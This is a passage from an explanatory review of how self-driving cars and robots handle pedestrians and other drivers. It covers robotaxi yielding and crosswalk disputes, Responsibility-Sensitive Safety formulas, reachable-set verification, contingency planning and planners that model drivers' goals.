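As a remedy, Soni and Fox tried a car that doesn't always yield, an idea that goes back to *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018). This is the best strategy when each side can signal its intention only by its position, because a car certain to yield at the last moment could not persuade the other side to yield earlier.

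In the simple game above, the car would have to drive on instead of yielding at least once in every 51 stand-offs to make pedestrians hesitate. If a fleet had a thousand stand-offs a day and people stepped out regardless, its cars would hit about 20 people a day. No operator could defend that, so the threat needs to be milder than a collision. Fox and colleagues suggest other kinds of signalling and mention small water pistols. Soni and Fox think an intrusion on personal space might be enough.

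In their experiment, pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. In three of the 540 crossings, the passenger had to make an emergency stop. The volunteers involved all said they had been deliberately testing whether the passenger would do it, and that they would have been less aggressive without that protection. This is how Millard-Ball expects people to treat a car that is sure to stop, but very few volunteers tested the emergency stop even though nearly all of them knew about it.

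### Do people take advantage of robotaxis?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often pedestrians step in front of robotaxis because they expect them to stop. Surveys and experiments offer only indirect evidence, and it conflicts. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an online survey of 493 people in Australia, who were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an autonomous vehicle than in front of a human driver, and thought it less dangerous. But when researchers in Versailles put 60 people in a virtual street, they set off later and took longer to cross in front of autonomous vehicles.

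Early observations in San Francisco pointed more to hesitation. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides that June and saw pedestrians and drivers give the car "a wide berth", apparently because they weren't sure it would slow down. But Large and colleagues cite hidden-driver studies in which pedestrians played with the vehicle to see what its sensors could do, or deliberately obstructed it. Newser's *It's a Risk of Driverless Taxis That May Come as a Surprise* (2024) summarises interviews with four Waymo passengers who were harassed from the street, in one case by a man who seemed to have a knife and tried to get in. A car that always stops may well make it easier to trap a passenger, but that is a different problem from ordinary pedestrians claiming priority.

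The evidence that robotaxis get stuck is better than the evidence that people make them get stuck. In Axios's *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader described Waymos that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. A planner that misjudges a harmless obstacle would freeze or overreact this way even if every pedestrian were polite.

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that bullying will build up gradually, as pedestrians, then cyclists and then delivery drivers learn that the cars always give way. That could still happen. Millard-Ball's argument is about a city where nearly all cars are autonomous, and San Francisco isn't one. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi there may still meet a human driver in the next lane. Meanwhile, the learning could be dangerous, because someone used to cars that always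 stop may try the same thing with one that doesn't. Researchers writing for Autonomous Vehicle International say their simulations show how this mix of vehicles could lead to more crashes during the transition.

### One foot in the crosswalk

In the best-known dispute between a pedestrian and robotaxis, the cars failed to yield. In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, filmed Waymos at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. He would take one step off the kerb, stop, and wait to see what the car did. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes his finding that the cars stopped about three times in ten, over more than 20 attempts. Fowler couldn't work out why they stopped on some attempts and not others, though darting into the street did make them stop.

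No car hit Fowler. The road had a 35 mph speed limit, and Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that many human drivers in the video didn't stop either. This was one person at one crosswalk, so it is weak evidence of how often Waymos yield in general.

In *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, Ionescu (2024) reports that Waymo said its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. According to the account on Slashdot, the software considers "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, along with the speed and closeness of other vehicles. Waymo added that a car might not stop if the cars next to it weren't yielding. The company didn't admit to breaking any law, but it acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement in how it interacts with pedestrians".

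Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for people in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts, and called Waymo's position "classic Silicon Valley hubris". Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that the cars should stop. He suggested they could "conspicuously stop" for anyone standing on the road in a marked crosswalk, which might encourage human drivers to do the same.

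Many careful pedestrians put a foot in the road and wait for the car to slow before they cross. Software that relies on forward motion to predict crossing will classify them as not crossing and keep its speed. They will then stay put, so the prediction will turn out to be correct even though they wanted to cross. Training the next version of the software on recordings of such encounters would reinforce the same prediction.

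An interaction-aware forecast would not necessarily help. It might correctly predict that Fowler would cross if the car slowed and wait if it didn't. A planner designed only to avoid collisions and make progress would then keep the car moving, since this would be both safe and quick. This reverses the roles in Millard-Ball's game, because here the car benefits from the pedestrian's caution. The planner also needs a reason to yield to someone who would otherwise wait. The crosswalk rule provides one, and a car can follow it without a sophisticated model of intention, as long as it can detect that someone is standing in the crosswalk.

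Waymo's point about neighbouring cars is more persuasive. If one car stops and the car in the next lane doesn't, the pedestrian may walk out from behind the stopped car into the path of the other. In the Versailles experiment reported in *Wait or cross?*, people accepted shorter gaps when an autonomous vehicle gave way in the near lane while ordinary cars were approaching in the far lane. Koopman hopes that a conspicuous stop would lead the other drivers to stop too. The right choice depends on how often they would, and neither Waymo's reply nor Koopman's suggestion includes data on this.

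### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Within months of Fowler's column, people in San Francisco noticed that the cars were driving more like humans. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, describes Waymos that start rolling forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has almost finished crossing. Most human drivers do this, although it is against the rules. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been following the changes, showed them to the Chronicle on a ride. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo said that assertive cars blend in better and are more predictable.

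In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and that it needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Cars that were too passive had become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human would go around the truck, and Waymos now do the same.

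Ludwick's explanation is about progress and other people's expectations. It doesn't mention pedestrians deliberately taking advantage of the cars, so the change is not evidence that Millard-Ball's prediction has come true. It does support the weaker claim that a very cautious car has trouble in dense traffic.

Some people outside the cars were less pleased. When Marc Schreiber crossed in front of a Waymo, it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. "I was taken off guard," he told Bindley. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn and spoke through a loudspeaker to an operator, who apologized. The police could not ticket a car without a driver, though California was about to change its law.

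An early start at a crosswalk is also hard to time. On the second day of the Stanford experiment, people walked around the car looking for a driver only when it crept forward after stopping. That car moved as they were about to step out, whereas Schreiber had already passed the bonnet. The same small movement can look like ordinary impatience or like a failure to see someone, depending on when it happens. To time it well, the software has to predict that the pedestrian will keep walking away. That prediction is usually right for an adult on the way to the gym, but a small child may turn round. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a robotaxi narrowly avoided a toddler in a crosswalk. Nobody was hurt, and a single near-miss can't show whether assertive driving contributed.

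## Can a car be safe without predicting what people want?

A car that can always stop in time doesn't need to know what anyone intends. For example, a car that waits for a crosswalk to clear completely doesn't have to predict whether a toddler might turn round. Engineers have turned this idea into mathematical safety rules, which work well for cars following one another. The rules are harder to apply to pedestrians, who can change direction within a step and often stand only a step from the road.

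### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed the best-known rules of this kind in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours of driving, and that the public would want autonomous vehicles to be a thousand times safer. By their estimate, showing that a car met this standard would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planner.

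The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A car must not hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. These rules limit the car's actions without specifying how its planner chooses them, so engineers can add them to any planner.

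For one car following another, RSS gives the shortest safe gap as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

where

- d is the gap between the two cars (zero if the formula gives a negative number)
- v is the speed of the rear car, and u is the speed of the front car
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b is the gentlest braking the rear car will then apply
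- B is the hardest braking it has to allow for from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. The front car might brake at up to 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vρ + ½aρ² | How far the rear car travels before it brakes | 7.75 m |
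| (v + aρ)²/2b | How far it travels while braking from 16 m/s | 32.00 m |
| u²/2B | How far the front car travels while braking | 14.06 m |
| d | The first two distances minus the third | 25.69 m |

At 15 m/s, a car covers 25.7 m in 1.7 seconds, so this gap is a little shorter than the two seconds the British Highway Code recommends.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car may carry on during its response time, but it must then brake until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and it can't hit anything without first getting too close. Whenever it gets too close, the formula guarantees that it still has room to brake, so it either returns to a safe distance or stops. The same argument applies the next time it gets too close. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a computer-checked proof of the rules for distance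 ahead and behind.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a car travelling alongside another doesn't have to react until one of them drifts towards the other.

The safe gap does not depend on what the driver ahead wants. It is the same whether the driver is braking for a dog, looking for a house number or trying to annoy the car behind. RSS comes closest to forecasting in its rule about avoiding other people's crashes. To plan an evasive manoeuvre, the car assumes that the other vehicle will keep accelerating or braking as it is now.

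### Checking everywhere another vehicle could be

Reachable-set verification applies the same reasoning to roads of any shape. For each moment in the next few seconds, the software calculates every position that another road user could occupy, given limits on how it can move. In the example above, the front car will travel at least 11 m in the next second, even under the hardest braking, and at least 14.06 m before it stops. The rear car needs a path on which it can stop without entering any position that the front car could still occupy. Under the same assumptions as before, this requires a gap of at least 25.7 m.

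In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the planner produces both a preferred path and a fail-safe path for emergencies. A separate program checks that the fail-safe path avoids any space other road users could occupy in the worst case. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes how to keep a verified fail-safe path available indefinitely. The car adopts a new plan only if it includes a verified fail-safe path. If the software can't find such a plan, the car follows the fail-safe path it already has.

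If the fail-safe path brakes gently, the check will reject ordinary plans more often, because other road users could move farther before the car stops. From 15 m/s, a car takes 3.75 seconds to stop at 4 m/s² but only 1.9 seconds at 8 m/s². The 2018 work uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

This kind of check also lets the planner guess. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model suggests manoeuvres, and the software uses reachable sets to check them in turn until it finds a safe one. The system uses ordinary forecasts to represent interactions with other vehicles, but relies on the sets for safety. If the language model misjudges another driver, the car may choose a clumsy manoeuvre, but the check should still rule out a dangerous one. An engineer could therefore think that guesses about intention improve driving but that safety doesn't depend on them.

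### What the car may assume about people

The argument depends on what limits are assumed on other people's behaviour. If the woman at the kerb could do anything physically possible, she could step out when the car's bumper was a metre away. A car with a response time of half a second that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within a metre only if it is travelling at about 1.5 m/s or less, roughly walking pace. Even at that speed, she could wait until the bumper was closer. If a car had to be able to stop whatever people did, it could never drive past anyone standing within reach of its path.

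RSS avoids this by giving one side priority. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and cars must be ready to yield. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car must be able to stay at least 50 cm away from someone standing in such a street. They get this figure by assuming that the person might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and would then slow down at the same rate. The calculation therefore relies on the person noticing the danger and stopping.

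Under RSS, a car may assume that people will stay off the road if there is a pavement and cars have priority, or if the pedestrian has a red light at a crossing. If someone steps out when the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If the car is closer than that and hits them, it is not responsible.

So a car can follow RSS and still hit someone. In the earlier example, the woman stepped out 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s, and the car stopped after 24.7 m. RSS also allows for the car speeding up at 2 m/s² while it responds, which raises the safe distance to 27.7 m. She stepped out closer than that, so under RSS the car would not have been at fault if it had hit her. RSS guarantees that a car won't cause a crash, as RSS defines causing one, but not that it will avoid every crash that better foresight could prevent.

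Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. They base RSS on the legal duty of care, under which drivers must take reasonable care but may also make reasonable assumptions about others. If B were infinite, the car would have to allow for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly, and the gap in the example would grow from 25.7 m to 39.75 m. They reject this because traffic could not flow normally. But if the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the safe gap is 28.5 m, and the proof no longer applies. They want regulators to choose the numbers because they determine what drivers may expect of one another.

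The choice is partly social. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS has to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and that the distinction depends on what a society accepts. For example, a car could change lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody behind had to adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this too cautious for most societies, so RSS lets a car move into a smaller gap and relies on the driver behind to respond. The formula expresses this social convention as a response time and a braking rate.

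Standards and laws rely on similar ideas. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, covers the assumptions that safety models should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. UN Regulation 157 forbids automated lane-keeping systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Careful drivers anticipate what people are about to do, but the Act's benchmark concerns how safe the car is, so a car could in principle meet it by other means.

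A list of foreseeable behaviours is a very simple model of people, with limits on what someone will do but no goals or beliefs. The same limits can't suit everyone. It may be reasonable to assume that an adult waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement, but not that a small child chasing a ball will. To treat them differently, a car has to tell them apart, which requires some judgement about what each is likely to do.

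The limits can also fail when other people break the rules. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that many proofs of fail-safe driving assume that surrounding vehicles behave as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic law. If they don't, the fail-safe manoeuvre might cause a crash. For example, if the car stops suddenly, a tailgating driver might hit it from behind.

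### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

Tight limits make the car less safe when people exceed them, and loose limits can stop it from moving. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) used the term "freezing robot problem" for a failure in planning. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though there is usually a way through. Soni and Fox used the same term for a vehicle that pedestrians exploit.

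Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can get stuck in a crowd even if it predicts each person's path perfectly. Many researchers had tried to make such predictions more accurate, because predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, and in a crowd the possible positions soon cover the whole floor. Suppose several people are walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder. Perfect predictions would show no gap between them, so the robot would have to go round or stop. But people in crowds make room for one another, and they would probably make room for the robot if it kept coming.

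A more precise forecast of fixed paths would therefore leave the robot just as stuck. What it needs is an interaction-aware forecast.

### A robot in a sun hat

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their robot had to travel 6 m through a crowd of ordinary diners. At first people hardly noticed it, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs with different planners and human operators.

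The noncooperative planner predicted where each person was going but assumed that nobody would make way. The cooperative planners started with separate forecasts for the robot and each person, then considered combinations of paths, treating a combination as unlikely if any two paths came too close together. In the most likely combinations, the robot and the people around it all gave way a little, and the robot followed its path from the best combination. One version gave each person a single goal, while the other allowed several possible destinations, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain.

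| Who or what controlled the robot | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Cooperative planner, one goal per person | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Cooperative planner, several possible goals | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Human operator | 85 | 0 |

These figures count unsafe runs, not actual collisions. A run was unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, and the test operator had to stop the robot. The operator stayed within a few metres throughout, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

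The difference between the noncooperative and cooperative planners is large, but some of it may be specific to this robot. The noncooperative planner didn't account for people moving aside, so it often sent the robot slowly along the walls, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely. The benefit of modelling several goals is less certain. The difference between 28% and 19% could be chance, and the single-goal planner also had more runs in the densest crowds (14, compared with 5 for the multi-goal planner).

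The team also tested a very simple reactive planner. It looked half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop from its top speed of 0.3 m/s, and drove the robot straight towards its goal at the fastest speed that seemed safe. This planner had no unsafe runs, but once there were more than 0.55 people per square metre, the robot stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

Trautman and colleagues conclude that a model of cooperation is important for both safety and efficiency, but the reactive planner suggests a narrower conclusion. The robot could be safe without such a model as long as it was allowed to stand still. It needed the model to get through a dense crowd safely. The model was also fairly simple, representing people's tendency to avoid each other but not what they believed about the robot.

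Better planning can reduce freezing without a model of cooperation, but perhaps not eliminate it. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from areas where it is likely to get stuck. The paper reports much less freezing than earlier methods, but acknowledges that a robot can't avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

Relying on people to cooperate is also safer in a cafeteria than on a road. If someone fails to move aside for a robot travelling at 0.3 m/s, the result may be a bruised shin. A car that kept driving at pedestrians because its planner predicted they would move aside would be much more dangerous. The closest equivalent on the road is probably slow, dense traffic, where a car may wait a long time for a gap because other drivers don't have to make one.

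### When crude forecasts were good enough

Some results suggest that a car could manage with very simple forecasts. In the best-known example, Schöller and colleagues found that a constant-velocity model predicted pedestrians' movements better than neural networks did. They explained that the networks had learned patterns specific to particular places. In one scene, filmed near a hotel, most people walked up and down the picture, while in the other scenes most walked across it. One standard network trained on the other scenes was off by an average of 2.91 m at the hotel, compared with 0.27 m for the constant-velocity model.

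Schöller and colleagues also found that a longer record of a person's past movement did not improve the networks' predictions, and that information about nearby pedestrians could make them worse. They concluded that interactions between pedestrians were too complex for these networks to predict and usually had little effect on where people went. These findings concern the networks of 2019 and pedestrians reacting to each other rather than to a car.

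Constant velocity does much worse over longer periods. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) compared it with a model that had learned the routes people usually take and the points where they choose between them. The learned model's predictions included the person's actual final location 95% of the time, compared with 39% for constant velocity. But avoiding a collision depends mostly on the next few seconds, which favours the simpler method. Some researchers still use it. For example, *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot planner that assumes constant velocity for anyone walking in a straight line.

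Simple rules have also done well at planning. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a large collection of real-world driving data with a simulator for testing them. The best learned planner in the study did worse than the intelligent driver model, a short formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how quickly that gap is closing.

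The planner that came first among 25 teams was a hybrid, though people often describe it as rule-based. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that it extended the intelligent driver model with a learned component that could adjust only the later part of the planned path. A planner can drive well without driving as a person would. This planner's rule-based part drove well in the simulator but scored only 42 out of 100 on a test of predicting the path a human driver would have taken.

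The contest result is now mostly of historical interest, because it compared a good set of rules with the learned planners of 2023, and learned planners have changed a lot since then. It also doesn't show that rules are enough where intentions matter most, since a planner can get a high average score from ordinary driving, which mostly requires keeping a sensible distance from the car ahead.

More recent work tends to combine the two approaches. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) gave a neural planner a backup that follows written rules about lane markings, right of way and emergency vehicles. If the neural planner's path looks too risky under these rules, the backup takes over. In simulated scenes where another vehicle ran a red light, adding the backup reduced collisions by 89%.

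The backup applied explicit rules without inferring what the other driver wanted. One rule gives priority to an emergency vehicle that is less than 20 m from the junction, or that the software expects to enter it within ten seconds. But the team wrote the right-of-way rules with these scenes in mind, and took some information, including other vehicles' speeds, directly from the simulator. The experiment shows that explicit rules can catch the kinds of mistakes the designers expected, but it is weaker evidence that they can catch unexpected ones.

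### Preparing for more than one intention

Contingency planning is an alternative to guessing what someone will do or assuming the worst. The software lists a few things the person might do and plans a response to each. The responses begin with the same movement, called the trunk, and split into branches at the point when the car should have enough information to choose one. The trunk therefore has to work for every possibility on the list. In practice, the car carries out only the first step of the trunk before planning again with new information.

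Suppose the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s and the woman at the kerb is 35 m ahead. She may cross or wait, and the planner predicts that her movement will show which within a second. If the car holds its speed for that second and she then steps out, it has 21.6 m left and needs 24.7 m to stop. If it instead slows gently at 2 m/s² for that second, it will be travelling at 11.4 m/s with 22.6 m left. It can then stop in 18.7 m, with almost 4 m to spare.

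If she waits, the car can speed up again at the same rate, having lost about 2 m, or 0.15 seconds. If the planner had assumed from the start that she would cross, the car would have stopped unnecessarily. The car might have hit her if the planner had assumed she would wait and she had crossed.

The planner did not have to decide which was more likely. Zheng and colleagues argue that contingency planning in general requires a safe response to each possible outcome, however unlikely. Probabilities can still help the planner decide how much time or comfort to give up for each outcome. Some systems also treat an outcome as certain once its estimated probability is high enough, perhaps 95%. The car's safety then depends on whether that estimate is reliable.

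Contingency planning covers only the possibilities on its list. If ten people are standing near the road and each may cross or wait, there are 1,024 combinations. Planners have to leave most of them out to keep up with traffic, and may leave out the one that happens. Zheng and colleagues therefore favour combining contingency planning with the worst-case methods described above. Every branch would end in a position from which the car has a verified way to stay safe, and a separate safety check would run continuously. Predictions of intention would then mainly help the car keep moving, and the safety check would catch many of the wrong ones.

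Many contingency planners also assume that other people won't react to the car. But in the example, the woman may cross because the car slows down, so the trunk affects which branch the car will need.

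## What do planners gain from a theory of mind?

A planner that models how people react to the car can make use of their reactions. On a busy motorway, a car that waits for a large gap may miss its exit. A human driver edges towards the next lane and relies on somebody there to slow down. To do the same, a planner has to predict how another driver will respond to a move the car hasn't made yet. One way is to work out what that driver wants.

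*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that uses a model of how a human driver will respond to the car's actions. In simulation, the car merged in front of a driver to make the driver slow down, blocked two lanes so that a driver would move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get another car to go first. The planner found these manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed, by searching for the plan with the highest score.

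### Inferring what a driver wants

The method starts with a reward function, a formula that scores every path a driver could take. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as a weighted sum of features the researchers choose by hand, such as distance to other cars and to the lane edges. Each weight represents how much the driver cares about that feature.

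The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning. People drive in a simulator, and the software looks for the weights that best explain what they did. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the usual assumption, which is that people are more likely to choose paths with a higher reward:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path))

Here R is the total reward for the path. Suppose a car starts to merge in front of a driver, who can either brake or hold speed. If 20 drivers in the recordings brake for every one who holds speed, exp(R(brake) − R(hold)) must equal 20, so the reward for braking is ln 20, or about 3 points, higher than the reward for holding speed. If braking loses the driver 1 point for lost progress, holding speed must lose 4 points for being so close to the merging car. One situation gives only the difference between the two rewards, so the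 software needs recordings of many situations to work out each weight.

Learned weights are useful because they also apply to situations nobody recorded. But the method can treat a driver's ignorance as a preference. The one driver in 21 who held speed may not have seen the merging car, yet the software would count holding speed as evidence that drivers mind being close to other cars a little less.

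### Choosing a plan by its effect on the other driver

Dragan gives three reasons why the planner shouldn't treat the encounter as a game and solve it: the computation is too slow, the game usually has many equilibria with no way to tell which one the other driver has in mind, and people don't solve games in their heads while driving.

Sadigh and colleagues simplified the problem by making the car the leader and the driver the follower. The driver treats the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. The planner works out this response for each plan it considers, then chooses the plan that gives the car the highest reward. The car carries out the first step of that plan, then plans again.

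Here is the merge from the earlier example, with invented rewards for the car.

| Car's plan | Driver's reward for holding speed | Driver's reward for braking | Predicted response | Car's reward if the prediction is right | Car's reward if the driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the driver to pass | 0 | −1 | Hold speed | −5 | −5 |
| Merge in front | −4 | −1 | Brake | −1 | −20 |

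A planner that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle assumes that the driver will hold speed whatever the car does. It scores waiting at −5 and merging at −20, so the car waits. If the planner instead predicts how the driver will respond to the car, the score for merging rises to −1 and the car merges.

The planner maximises only the car's own reward, although designers can include benefits to others in that reward. If the car would lose only 1.5 points by waiting, it would still merge, because merging would lose it only 1 point. If the driver's reward were added to the car's, the car would wait, because the two would lose 2 points in total if it merged and only 1.5 if it waited.

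Real plans are sequences of steering and acceleration, so the software can't list them all. It starts with one plan and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises the reward. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives the formula for that direction:

dR/du = ∂R/∂u + (∂R/∂h)(∂h/∂u)

R is now the car's reward, u is the car's plan and h is the driver's predicted response. The term ∂h/∂u measures how much the driver's response changes when the car's plan changes. If a planner treats people as moving obstacles, this term is zero, so the planner never finds a plan that works by getting someone to make room.

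Ten licensed drivers tried the planner in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Sometimes the autonomous car had an ordinary reward for going fast and avoiding collisions. At other times, it got extra reward for slowing the driver down, moving the driver left or right, or getting the driver to go first at an intersection. All of these effects occurred, though people did not respond exactly as the model predicted. The study shows that the planner can influence real people in a simulator. It leaves open whether this influence makes anyone safer and whether it respects the people being influenced.

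In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues call planners that treat drivers as moving obstacles "physically safe" but defensive and hard to read. Sadigh's later overview describes driving with a theory of mind as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". Together, these descriptions suggest that a theory of mind mainly helps cars make progress and be understood.

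A car can also act to learn about a driver. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues added a bonus for plans likely to reveal a driver's style or level of attention. The car then edged towards the driver's lane, since an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on. This identified drivers' style or attention significantly better than watching passively. Because a distracted driver might not brake, the car would have to start the test with enough room to move back.

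### How much does the other driver care?

Drivers differ in how willing they are to give way. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, represent this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against someone else's. It is an angle, φ, in the formula

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

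Suppose an autonomous car is waiting to turn left across traffic. An oncoming driver could slow down, which would delay the driver by 2 seconds and save the car 6.

| Kind of driver | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on the car's reward | Value of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | −5.7 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | +2.8 |
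| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | +6 |

In this example, a driver slows down if φ is above about 18°. The car can't measure φ directly, so its software predicts a path for each possible value and finds the value whose path best matches what the driver does. In laboratory experiments, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic, or egoistic, so assuming that everyone is selfish would often be wrong.

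Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline treated the other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error by 5%. Giving each driver the single angle that fitted best reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the angle. These percentages refer to mean squared error, so the 25% reduction is only about a 13% reduction in the square root, which is the error in metres.

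The angle seems closer to a running estimate of whether a driver intends to yield than to a measure of character. In one recorded merge, the driver behind first left no room, and the software estimated an egoistic angle. A few seconds later the driver dropped back, and the estimate became more prosocial. Once the other car was in, the driver closed the gap, and the estimate became egoistic again. A stable personality trait wouldn't change twice in one merge. An estimate of current intention is useful for prediction but gives the car less warning than a stable trait would. In a simulated merge, the estimate was unreliable until the two cars began to affect each other.

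Schwarting and colleagues tested the planner itself only in simulation. In their left-turn example, the car waited for two egoistic drivers to pass and turned when an altruistic third driver slowed down. The researchers had programmed these simulated drivers to have a social value orientation.

Designers can also choose how selfish the car should be. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) reports a simulator study with 21 people in which an autonomous car and a human driver had to merge into each other's lanes. The researchers tried six levels of selfishness, and both the car and the driver merged sooner when the car balanced its own reward against the driver's.

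Drivers also differ in how far they reason about each other. In level-k models, a level-0 driver doesn't reason about others and might simply hold speed. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level 0, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. If two cars are heading for the same gap, a level-1 driver brakes, a level-2 driver goes, expecting the other to brake, and a level-3 driver brakes, expecting the other to go. Misjudging a driver by one level therefore reverses the prediction. The planner built by Sadigh and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the human driver responds to the car's plan without trying to change it. Schwarting and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium.

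### Three ways to learn a merge

These results don't show that a planner needs theory of mind, because a neural network might learn to predict people's reactions without modeling their goals. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) directly compared planners with and without theory of mind in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction).

The simulated road has three lanes. The autonomous car starts in the middle lane and has to move left because there are trucks ahead of it in the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver approaches from behind, in either the left or the middle lane. The car can wait for the driver to pass and then pull in behind, or merge in front and rely on the driver to slow down. Merging in front earns more reward because the car makes more progress.

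The simulated driver's goals are to move forward, stay in its lane and on the road, drive smoothly and keep away from other cars. Given the autonomous car's plan, it chooses its best response over the next five time steps.

The team gave this task to three kinds of learner. The theory-of-mind learner modelled the driver as maximising a reward and used inverse reinforcement learning to find that reward's weights. The black-box learner used a neural network to predict the driver's path from the recent movements of both cars and the autonomous car's plan. These two learners then searched for the best plan given their predictions. The model-free learner made no predictions about the driver and learned by trial and error which actions earned reward.

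The researchers trained the black-box learner in three ways to see what data it needed.

| Learner | Data about the driver's reactions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Encounters with a car moving at constant speed | Could merge in front from the start, and improved with data |
| Black box | The same encounters | Kept letting the driver pass |
| Black box | Encounters produced by its own plans | Kept letting the driver pass |
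| Black box | Its own encounters plus examples of the best possible driving | Earned about as much as theory of mind, with roughly ten times the data |
| Model-free | Its own trial and error, with several orders of magnitude more data | Never came close to the others' best results |

The theory-of-mind learner had a big advantage. It was given exactly the features and planning method that the simulated driver used, so it only had to learn the right weights. Nobody has such an accurate description of real drivers. Swamy and colleagues chose this setup to measure how much a perfect theory of mind would help before testing flawed ones.

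The model-free learner was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn everything from rewards, while the other learners had a model of how cars move and could compare plans before acting. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against driving without a model of people.

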